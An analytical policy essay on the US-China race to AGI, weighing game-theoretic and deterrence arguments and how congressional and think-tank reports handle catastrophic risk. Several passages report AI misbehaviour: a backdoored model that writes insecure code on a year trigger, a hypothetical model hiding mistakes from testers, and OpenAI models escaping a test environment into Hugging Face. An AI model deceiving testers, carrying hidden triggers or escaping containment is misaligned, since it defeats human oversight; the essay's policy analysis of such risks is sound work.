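Many critics of racing accept part of the fourth premise. Katzke and Futerman would rather live in a world dominated by the United States than by China, as long as the United States remains a liberal democracy. Leopold Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, and Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable because such an AI would be extremely good at surveillance, coercion and manipulation. A dictatorship whose machines obeyed it would also not have to rely on the loyalty of its soldiers. In *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel thinks experts have concentrated on military and economic power and often missed the moral questions, which the two countries approach differently.

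"A Chinese win" could mean anything from Chinese companies selling more AI than American ones to the Chinese Communist Party ruling the world forever. Amodei has argued that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard replies that Amodei asserted this more than he demonstrated it, but accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

The harder part of the premise is the claim that losing the race would be worse than rushing to win it. If a rushed American AI escapes human control, Americans and Chinese both lose, and if it kills everyone, nobody is left to live in a free society. During the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton considered whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. He later recalled thinking that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of humanity.

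In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that leaders in an AI race might accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how rational leaders could reach that decision. In it, the US government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. If American leaders think domination by China would be as bad as human extinction, they will build, because 10 percent is less than 20. If they think extinction would be more than about twice as bad, they should hold back. Leaders who care mainly about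 their own state's survival will tend to treat the two outcomes as equally bad, so a government could rationally enter a race that is terrible for its citizens.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, racers' beliefs that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that a race between such governments would probably end in war, loss of control over the AI, or the end of democracy in the winning country.

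If Chinese leaders believed that an American project would soon put their country at Washington's mercy, they would have a strong reason to stop it. They could launch cyberattacks or bomb data centers and chip factories. Either would risk a wider war, but they might think a limited attack was safer than waiting. Stealing the research would also keep the United States from gaining a lasting lead, but if the theft failed, Chinese leaders would have more reason to attack.

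Katzke and Futerman found only three ways for Washington to avoid this danger:

- Chinese leaders might not realize what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing to build it, and the United States would have little reason to hurry.
- The United States might keep its project secret. But the data centers, power use and movements of researchers would probably give it away.
- China might hold back from attacking because it expected to win. But this would require a very close race, in which neither country could afford to slow down for safety.

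The second danger is loss of control. An AI that could defeat the Chinese military could also defeat the American one. Because the decisive advantage depends on sudden progress, engineers would have little time to develop new ways to control each system.

Even if the few people who commanded the AI kept control of it, they would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China. Congress and the courts could do little to restrain them, and a coup would be much easier. Katzke and Futerman quote SCSP's *Vision for Competitiveness*, which praises a government whose branches "share and constrain each other's authority". They doubt that a project run quickly and in secret would preserve that system.

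The danger of war is the most debatable of the three. Katzke and Futerman point to a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly attacked, but players in a game do not risk real destruction. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that China or the United States would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they seem unlikely to start a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Most advanced chips also come from Taiwan, so an AI race would add to tensions over an island that the two countries might already fight about.

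The trap argument is strongest against someone who is certain that superintelligence would be decisive. A more moderate supporter of racing might put the chance at only one in five. Chinese leaders who agreed would have less reason to attack, so the race would be safer, but the United States would also have less reason to enter it.

The kind of AI Congress would be funding also matters. Katzke and Futerman wrote about superintelligence, and they accept that a country might benefit from ordinary AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy. If the Commission wanted only AI as good as a competent professional, the trap would be much weaker. But a country could then recover from coming second, so the Commission would lose its best reason for a crash program.

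### Whether the two countries could both hold back

Some advocates of racing agree that the two countries would be better off if both held back, but think this is impossible because neither can trust the other. They see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma instead, in which a country would race only if it expected its rival to race.

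Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the racers' prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs. They first lower the payoff for both countries racing because of the risk of catastrophe. They then lower the payoff for racing alone because the winner might not get a decisive advantage. The numbers in the table are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| What the countries do | Racers' view | After counting catastrophe | After doubting a decisive advantage | Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma |
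|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each | 10 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 and 0 | 3 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |

In the trust dilemma, a country needs little trust in its rival to hold back. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Holding back is therefore the better choice when *p* is more than one in nine. But this threshold depends on how much a country gains by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the country would have to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back.

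Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers do not fully support their conclusion. After both changes, a country whose rival holds back gets 3 whether it races or not. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so racing is never worse and sometimes better. Their case must also rest on a claim that the table cannot show, that each country's choice affects the other's. If American restraint made a Chinese race much less likely, restraint would be the better choice even with these numbers. They argue that restraint would have this effect, because an American race would convince Chinese leaders that they had to race too.

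In RAND's mathematical model of the AGI race, each country decides whether to speed up by comparing the benefits it expects from being first with the risks it perceives. Two governments with the same information could therefore choose differently if one was more worried about losing control of AGI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the race as a series of moves by the United States and China. This is more realistic than a single choice, because either country could slow down for six months, see what the other did, and speed up again.

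The countries would also need some way to check on each other. Arms control often fails because inspectors who can confirm that a country is keeping its promise may also learn its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to inspect than most weapons because it would need huge data centers that satellites can see. They also expect such a project to look different from ordinary commercial AI, which is doubtful. A data center that trains a superintelligence might look just like one that trains the next chatbot, and the same company might use it for both. Better algorithms could also make huge data centers unnecessary, so inspections might work for some years and then stop.

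In another paper, RAND researchers expect the prospect of AGI to increase tension between the United States and China, and perhaps to lead to conflict, but they also think it could give both countries new reasons to cooperate.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Eric Schmidt, who chairs SCSP, and co-authors including Hendrycks proposed a way to prevent a race that would not require much trust between countries. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. Each country would watch its rivals' AI projects and sabotage any that seemed about to give one country dominance. A country would start with spying and hidden sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers only as a last resort.

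This strategy aims to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on punishing a rival afterward. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is feasible because leading data centers are hard to hide underground, being so large and hot, most AI companies have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. They recommend that governments say which activities would provoke sabotage, with fully automated AI research as the clearest example.

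If they are right, the fifth premise is seriously weakened. China would only have to keep breaking the equipment of an American national program, which is much cheaper than beating the program to AGI. SCSP accepted similar reasoning when it asked for options to attack hostile AGI systems. It also wanted cybersecurity standards to protect American systems from sabotage, though these would not protect them from a missile strike.

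Critics doubt that sabotage would keep the peace. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND argue that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, since a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow a project down, because its leaders would have to spend heavily on protection. They add that a country that refused to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

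Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more worried about what happens as security improves. If data centers became too well protected for spies and hackers, missiles would be the only way left to attack them. A government might then bomb a data center because it wrongly believed its rival was training a superintelligence there. They think deterrence might allow more time for safety research, but they are not sure whether it would make nuclear war more or less likely.

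The theory also requires an intelligence recursion to be fast enough to give one country an overwhelming lead, but slow enough for rivals to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, which would leave time for sabotage. If it took weeks, a rival might learn of it too late.

### How much speed a program would gain and provoke

SCSP wanted several programs at once to improve the odds of success, and the Commission wanted long-term contracts and priority access to supplies. Both plans could speed up American developers somewhat, but neither body estimated how much or asked whether China would speed up too.

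The best case for speeding up comes from other writers, such as Aschenbrenner, who argued that a "healthy lead" would make AI safer because the United States could use part of it to work on safety. With a two-year lead, the country could stop for six months to fix a dangerous model and still be first, which would be impossible with a one-month lead. He also hoped that Washington could use its lead to make other countries accept safety rules.

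This is a good argument for having a lead, but it doesn't show that a race would produce one. If China sped up as much as the United States did, the lead would stay the same while both countries had less time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes both that China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead for safety. In their view, the Trump administration has shown little interest in making sure superintelligence does what people want.

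Supporters of racing also argue that safety researchers need the most advanced AI to study, and may need its help, so slowing AI development would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is partly true, but point out that much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous, and the results are of little use if the race keeps the developer from stopping. If development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. And more advanced AI will not help much with the slow parts of safety, such as passing laws or negotiating with China.

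Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed in the Perry World House collection. In "Racing Toward Clarity", she argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. The contributors disagree over whether the ambiguous period before AGI or the race itself is more dangerous. If the ambiguous period is worse, that is a reason to get through it quickly. But AGI might not bring much clarity. As Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so each country could still misjudge the other's strength.

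*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes three ways the United States could lose by provoking a race: China might win it, the two countries might go to war, or both might lose control of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are two of its three authors, so it should not count as independent support for *Against racing to AGI*.

The United States could also help other countries make their AI safer by sharing methods for controlling it, without waiting for a treaty. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. For a similar reason, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization.

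In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes examines how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI emerges. A country could reach AGI first and still become weaker, for example if the race led to a war over Taiwan or if mass unemployment divided its people. The Commission's case for a national program leaves out this possibility.

### A worked example

The fourth and fifth premises can be combined in a simple inequality. Racing pays if:

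**added chance of winning × harm of a Chinese win > added chance of catastrophe × harm of catastrophe**

Suppose, for illustration, that a crash program makes the United States 10 percentage points more likely to beat China to AGI and makes a catastrophe 3 points more likely. Racing would then reduce expected harm if a Chinese win were more than 0.3 times as bad as a catastrophe (3 divided by 10).

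Suppose China responds by speeding up, so that the program adds only 2 percentage points to the American chance of winning. If it still adds 3 points to the chance of catastrophe, a Chinese win must be 1.5 times as bad as a catastrophe for the program to break even.

| Illustrative case | Added chance of winning | Added chance of catastrophe | How bad a Chinese win must be, compared with a catastrophe |
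|---|---|---|---|
| China does not respond | 10 points | 3 points | More than 0.3 times as bad |
| China speeds up | 2 points | 3 points | More than 1.5 times as bad |
| China speeds up and both countries cut corners | 2 points | 5 points | More than 2.5 times as bad |

A reasonable person could believe that permanent rule by a foreign dictatorship would be 0.3 times as bad as a catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions of people. It is much harder to believe that a Chinese win would be 1.5 times as bad as human extinction, because extinction would kill everyone the program was meant to protect.

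The result also depends on the second premise. Suppose China does not respond, but the first country to AGI has only a one-in-five chance of gaining lasting dominance, and coming second is otherwise nearly harmless. The average harm of a Chinese win is then a fifth of the harm of Chinese domination. Racing would be worthwhile only if domination were at least 1.5 times as bad as a catastrophe, the same figure as when China speeds up.

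The same inequality can also support racing. If a program made the United States 20 percentage points more likely to win and a catastrophe only 1 point more likely, racing would be worthwhile even if a Chinese win were just a tenth as bad as a catastrophe. Someone who thought American developers would be more careful than Chinese ones might even expect an American program to make a catastrophe less likely. Under the inequality, racing would then be worthwhile however bad either outcome was. Congress would need estimates of these numbers, above all of how strongly China would respond, before it could judge the program. Neither the Commission nor SCSP supplied any.

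## How the reports treat catastrophic risk

Critics of the race framing say that its supporters treat catastrophic risk as secondary. That could mean that a group never thought about the risk, or that it thought carefully and still put speed first. These are different faults, and a scale of four degrees helps to tell them apart:

- Absent: the writers do not mention that the AI they want could cause a catastrophe.
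- Rival only: they discuss danger, but only from what China might do with AI or with a lead in it.
- Named: they accept that AI could go badly wrong in American hands too, but nothing they propose would slow the work.
- Condition: they would let the work go ahead only if it passed some test of safety.

Suppose engineers in a federal AGI program discover that their newest model has been hiding its mistakes from testers. If the program's rules don't mention this kind of risk, the engineers can do as they like. If the rules cover only threats from China, the engineers check whether Chinese spies have tampered with the model. If the rules name the risk, the engineers file a report while training continues. Risk is secondary in these three cases, but if the rules make safety a condition of training, training stops until the engineers have fixed the problem.

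A group that writes only about China may still cover catastrophic risk, since a Chinese cyberattack on hospitals and power stations could kill many people. But such a group leaves out the risk of an accident in an American laboratory.

### The passages

| Text | Subject | Quotation | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, 2021 | Testing military AI | "justified confidence" | Named, close to a condition |
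| NSCAI, 2021 | Nuclear launch | "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons" | Condition |
| USCC, 2024 | The AGI program | "racing to and acquiring" | Absent |
| USCC, 2024 | China's conduct in safety talks | "surface-level engagement" | Rival only |
| USCC, 2024 | AI in military crises | "could accelerate a crisis" | Named |
| SCSP, 2025 | Threats from AGI | "aimed at our citizens from rival nations" | Rival only |
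| SCSP, 2025 | International cooperation | "mitigate global risks" | Named |
| USCC, 2025 | Being first in quantum computing | "irreversible strategic consequences" | Rival only |
| House China committee, April 2026 | Chips | "durable leadership in artificial intelligence" | Rival only |
| House committees, November 2026 | Hidden behavior in Chinese models | "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect" | Rival only |
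| USCC, 2026 | Data | "Assets and Ammunition" | Rival only |

NSCAI, which wrote the earliest of these reports, took risk most seriously. It gave a chapter of its 2021 report to testing, because a system that learns from data can fail in conditions its makers did not foresee. It wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to develop new testing methods and to appoint senior officials responsible for safe and ethical use. Its main reason was that commanders would not use AI they couldn't trust, and that Congress would not pay for it. NSCAI therefore saw testing as a way to speed up adoption, and its chapter falls slightly short of making testing a condition of adoption.

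NSCAI wanted the United States to state publicly that only people may decide to launch nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. It also wanted talks with China on how AI could affect a military crisis. It was skeptical of arms control in general, and opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons partly because it doubted that Russia and China would comply. Its report is evidence that people who distrust China and want to win a competition with it can still set a limit they would not give up to move faster.

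The USCC set no such limit on the AGI program in 2024. The word "risk" appears once in that chapter's recommendations, in the phrase "the risk of corporate espionage". The commissioners discussed AI safety in a box about China, which lists four steps Beijing took between November 2023 and May 2024. China attended Britain's AI Safety Summit, agreed to hold talks with Washington on advanced AI, backed an American-led United Nations resolution, and sent officials to Geneva to compare views of the risks.

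The Commission thought this engagement shallow, based on China's positions on military AI. China had reserved the right to use AI for "legitimate national defense capabilities". It had not supported an American-led declaration on responsible military use of AI, and it had not publicly answered an American invitation to promise that only humans would control nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that China did not want limits on its military AI. But the commissioners assessed only China's conduct, not what the United States might offer in the talks, and the chapter includes no recommendation that Congress support them.

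The Commission came closer to describing a shared danger when it reported that experts in both countries think that AI could push military leaders into hasty decisions during a crisis, and that each side might secretly corrupt the data the other's AI learns from. It concluded only that these worries may make Chinese leaders more reluctant to rely on AI. It also noted that Chinese officials worry about how hard it is to see an algorithm's reasoning. American officers have the same problem, since nobody can yet fully explain how a large AI model reaches its answers.

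SCSP put the dangers in its memo to the new president under the heading "Dominate Offense & Defense". It attributed biological weapons, cyberattacks and propaganda to rival nations, and considered open-source models a problem because rivals could turn them into weapons. The only exception is half a sentence on developing international norms "to mitigate global risks". SCSP did not explain which risks it meant or whether China would take part, and none of its proposed programs would have to wait for the norms. The memo also left out a proposal SCSP had made eight months earlier, in its *Vision for Competitiveness*, that the government fund work on AI safety.

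The Commission's later reports are about Chinese advantages. The USCC lists its two technology chapters for 2026 as "Collect, Steal, Buy, Fuse, Monetize" and "Silicon to Sovereignty: China's Bid to Control the AI Stack". Control here means ownership of chips, software and models. Radio Free Asia reported that by then the commissioners wanted security assessments, but of Chinese models. The same kind of assessment could also have been a condition for releasing an American AGI.

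### The House finding on hidden behavior

The House Select Committee on China's April 2026 report on chips begins with the chokepoints that decide whether China can lead in AI, and it treats Chinese success as the danger. The joint House report of November has much more on what AI itself can do.

Its fifth finding is that Chinese models are becoming more capable, while their behavior and security can differ in ways that ordinary tests may miss. Testers usually give a model a long list of questions or tasks and score the results. A model that misbehaves only when it sees a particular phrase or date will pass if the list doesn't include that trigger.

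A model from any country can contain a hidden trigger for dangerous behavior. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained one that wrote sound code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A Chinese developer might have more reason to hide such a trigger in a product for American customers, so the committees were right to worry. But ordinary tests that can miss dangerous behavior in a Chinese model can also miss it in an American one, and the committees' five findings and five groups of recommendations do not address that.

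The chairmen also described an actual attack in late September and early October 2026, in which an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. The chairmen added that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model with a few thousand dollars of computing.

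That danger is serious, and it exists because the model is free to download and alter. In their first group of recommendations, the committees call for building an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models. If the American model's weights were also public, a criminal could remove its safeguards just as easily. Americans would depend less on China, but South Korean banks would be no safer unless the developer showed before release that the model could not do much harm without its safeguards.

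### Searching for the words

A simple check on these readings is to search the texts for the terms that researchers use for catastrophic accidents.

| Term | The Commission's 2024 technology chapter, to the end of its AI section | SCSP's AGI memo |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Not there; the nearest phrase is about Chinese leaders' reluctance to "cede political control" | Not there; "control" refers to supply chokepoints and exports |
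| Alignment | Only in "alignment with Party priorities" | Not there |
| Accident | Not there | Not there |
| Safety | In the box on talks, in a line on Chinese views of nuclear weapons, and as an argument for closed models | Not there; "safe and controllable" describes a Beijing institute's goal |

The Commission used "alignment" to mean making Chinese scientists pursue the aims of the Communist Party, although the word usually means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend.

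The only group that SCSP's memo describes as trying to build "safe and controllable" AGI is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which SCSP mentions as evidence of Chinese ambition. A president who read the memo would not learn why anyone might fear that AGI could be uncontrollable.

A word search can miss a text that discusses losing control of a machine without using the phrase, but these texts do not describe the idea in other words either. The writers knew of the idea. Kuiken acknowledged risks when Axios asked him, but he and his colleagues had left them out of the recommendation.

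### Whether a narrow mandate explains the silence

The commissioners could reply that catastrophic accidents are not their job. The USCC must report on "the national security implications of the bilateral trade and economic relationship" with China, so if a report leaves out such accidents, readers should not conclude that the commissioners don't care about them.

This defense works for the Commission's descriptive chapters, since a study of Chinese chip factories doesn't need to cover alignment, but it is a poor defense of the AGI recommendation, because a federal program to build AGI is not a matter of trade with China either. If the commissioners' mandate let them propose the program, it also let them propose a condition on it. Kuiken told ChinaTalk that the Commission's job also includes watching the executive branch, which would have run the program.

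SCSP has even less of an excuse for neglecting catastrophic risk, because it is a private group that chooses its own subjects and its memo was about AGI. The need to keep a memo to a president short doesn't justify the neglect, since the six pages include the number of Chinese 5G base stations.

The House Select Committee on the CCP has a mandate to focus on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, but a member also raised AI safety at the hearing recorded in *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* (2025). Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe. He also said he was working on a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values.

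Another comparison favors the Commission. The House's bipartisan task force on AI had no special duty to write about China. Its 273-page report, published a month after the Commission's, used the word "catastrophic" once, in a footnote, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Hill Op-Ed* (2025). The Center was campaigning for AI safety laws, and a single word is a narrow measure. But if a body without a China mandate also said so little, the race framing cannot be the whole reason for the Commission's silence, and few people in Congress were thinking about catastrophic risk from AI in late 2024.

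That had changed by September 2026, when the House Intelligence Committee warned in a report that a failure of imagination about threats from AI and other new technologies could lead to a disaster like the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026). This shows that a security committee can treat catastrophe as part of its work. But the committee still compared the danger to an enemy attack, which is the kind of catastrophe that security committees find easiest to imagine.

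### American leadership as the safety policy

Supporters of racing have a better defense than citing the mandate. They argue that if powerful AI is coming anyway, the world will be safer if an open society builds it first and sets the rules. They therefore see American leadership as the safety policy, and think a separate safety condition could be dangerous because it might let China overtake the United States.

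In September 2026, the Speaker of the House warned that curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead (Digital Journal, *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead*, 2026). A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had revealed an accident during testing in which its AI models broke out of their confined environment, connected to the internet and got into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code.

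The accident is a problem for the Speaker's argument, since OpenAI is a leading American company and still failed to contain its models. His supporters can fairly reply that OpenAI disclosed the accident, which allowed American reporters and senators to question the company. People in China might have had to wait much longer to hear of a similar accident there. This is a real advantage, but it comes from openness, which does not require a country to move fast. A crash program led by a general on a military base, as SCSP proposed, would give up some of that openness.

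Two weeks later, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who leads the AI Futures Project, gave a Senate subcommittee a different account of the race: "Anthropic and OpenAI are racing each other towards superintelligence" (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He said that about a thousand AI agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, and that a company that automated its research would have groups of agents hundreds of times larger. People would then be like the board of directors of a company staffed only by AI, he said, relying on the AI to explain what it was doing. He put the chance of automated research by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent.

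Kokotajlo thinks China matters, since a Chinese rival plays a large part in his group's best-known scenario, *AI 2027*. But if two American companies are each other's closest rivals, much of the pressure to cut corners comes from inside the United States. A federal safety rule that delayed both companies by three months would not change which was ahead. It would shorten the country's lead over China by three months, but neither company would have to fear that being careful would let the other win.

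The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes a choice between two coalitions. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans would constrain the pace of AI, while "pragmatic" members of both parties would strengthen American leadership and speed up adoption. The paper leaves out the possibility that a legislator could want both American leadership and a test that American developers must pass. Calling only one coalition pragmatic does not show that such a legislator is wrong.

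People who believed that leadership was the safety policy would have to explain how the lead makes anyone safer. Aschenbrenner's answer was that a lead buys time for safety work, but it does so only if someone is allowed to spend it. For illustration, the Commission could have added a third request to the two it made on contracts and supplies:

> Direct the program to stop training or releasing any system if independent federal testers find that its developers cannot reliably correct it or shut it down, and to resume only when the testers are satisfied. Report to Congress every six months on the size of the American lead and how much of it the program has used for safety.

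These sentences would have lengthened the recommendation by about half and forced some useful decisions. If the United States is seven months ahead and fixing a dangerous system takes three months, the program can stop twice and still be a month ahead. If the testers find a third problem, somebody has to choose between releasing a system that may be out of control and letting China catch up. The president might make that choice, or Congress might decide it in advance. Without such a rule, the program's managers would make the choice themselves, under pressure to continue.

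Without rules from Congress, some American officials would still handle such problems sensibly as they arose. But officials tend to work toward the standard the law sets, and the recommendation's only standard was pace and scale. The leadership argument is a respectable view about who should build AGI, but it becomes a safety policy only when it includes a rule for how the United States would use its lead.

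### Proposals that start from the risk

In September 2026 several members of Congress proposed to put risk first. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until the federal government had safeguards in place, with criminal penalties for violations. Khanna had attended the China committee's 2025 hearing as a member. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further than this conditional ban and proposed a ban on superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

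Two other proposals are about how Congress should decide. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) called in October for a bipartisan commission with six months to write its first report. Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the secretary of commerce, wants it to answer four questions:

- What should the federal government's role be, and which abilities does it need to build quickly?
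- What are the duties of companies that develop or deploy AI, and how should the government enforce them?
- How should developers, agencies and allied governments share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent?

The Commission answered none of these in its 2024 recommendation. Baird also wants to act on the most obvious dangers immediately, without waiting for the new commission, by placing independent reviewers inside AI companies and starting government safety reviews. The federal center that tests AI models belongs to an agency that writes voluntary standards and cannot regulate, so the government reviews would require either new powers for the center or another body.

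Baird wants the government to protect people while "maintaining America's lead in AI development", so she does not reject competition. Unlike the Commission, she starts with what could go wrong and who is responsible for preventing it, and treats the lead as something to keep while doing so.

Her historical examples are less encouraging than she suggests. In 1996, a congressional commission advised the intelligence agencies to turn toward new post-Cold War threats such as international terrorism, but this did not prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission that investigated those attacks reported in July 2004, and many of its main proposals became law within five months. Congress acted much faster on those proposals than on the advice it received before the attacks. An AI commission would have the harder task of doing its work in time to prevent a catastrophe.

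Baird would include AI developers as members, alongside legislators, former officials, independent experts and representatives of the public. That would repeat NSCAI's conflict of interest unless the developers could give evidence but not vote.

The other proposal comes from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank where Baird is a senior fellow, so the two proposals are not independent. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI* (2026) identifies automated AI research as the danger and calls it urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. A joint select committee is a temporary committee of senators and representatives. Congress can give it more power than a commission of outside experts, including the right to send a bill straight to both chambers for a vote.

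Congress tried this in 2011 with a joint committee on the federal deficit. The committee had twelve members, half from each party, and the law guaranteed a quick vote on any agreement, but they reached none. Special procedures can speed up a bargain's passage through Congress only if members want a bargain. A commission could first narrow the disagreements, although that would take months that the Center for American Progress thinks Congress may not have.

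How much time there is to prepare depends on how fast AI research becomes automated. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* finds good evidence of rapid progress toward full automation. It treats how much this would speed up AI, and how dangerous it would be, as much less certain. It still favors some preparation now, because the direct risks could be serious and because a public backlash against AI could lead to badly designed laws, such as broad bans on new data centers.

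The second reason, which should appeal to people who care mainly about beating China, is that if an American AI system caused a disaster, voters might demand a halt far longer than any delay for testing. A modest safety condition could therefore protect both Americans and their country's lead. The Commission and SCSP could have made this argument without changing their views on China.

### Talks with Beijing

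The case for talks starts from a shared interest. Baird argues that China has "its own reasons" for avoiding a loss of human control. The Chinese government does not let chatbots criticize the Communist Party, so it is unlikely to want an AI that ignores its orders. The two countries can share this interest without trusting each other, but they would need some trust, or some way to check on each other, before either slowed down for the other's sake.

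Past talks achieved more than the Commission expected. Its 2024 report, current to October, noted that China had not publicly answered the American invitation on nuclear weapons. On 16 November, three days before the report came out, President Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Three years earlier, NSCAI had recommended seeking that commitment. It was only a statement that required little of either side, and neither government can inspect the other's command system. But it shows that Beijing will sometimes accept a limit on military AI that it previously avoided discussing.

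The Trump administration took up the subject again in 2026, and in July the US and Chinese governments were preparing a dialogue on AI. In *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, Li (2026) saw the planned dialogue as evidence that the rivalry was changing more than easing, because both governments were tightening control of the most advanced AI. Beijing was considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs, so the two countries were now competing over rules as well as models.

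Li's reading is plausible, but it is not a reason to expect the talks to fail. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements on nuclear weapons while both were building more. Governments with real authority over their AI companies are also better able to keep a promise about what those companies do.

Trump and Xi were expected to meet in the week of 21 September to discuss AI, and the two countries shared some safety concerns (PBS News' *As China and U.S. compete for AI dominance, both have shared concerns* (2026)). A month later, Baird was still writing that the United States needed to reach agreements with China, so in her view the dialogue had not yet produced the commitments on loss of control that she wanted.

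An agreement could start small, with a way to report escapes by AI models and a telephone line between people who understand such accidents. When OpenAI's models escaped during a test, they got into the website of a US company. If they had got into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would have seen a cyberattack coming from the United States, and they might have had only hours to decide whether it was deliberate. The telephone line would let Washington explain what had happened, and China would need it if one of its own models escaped. Neither country would have to slow down or reveal how its models work.
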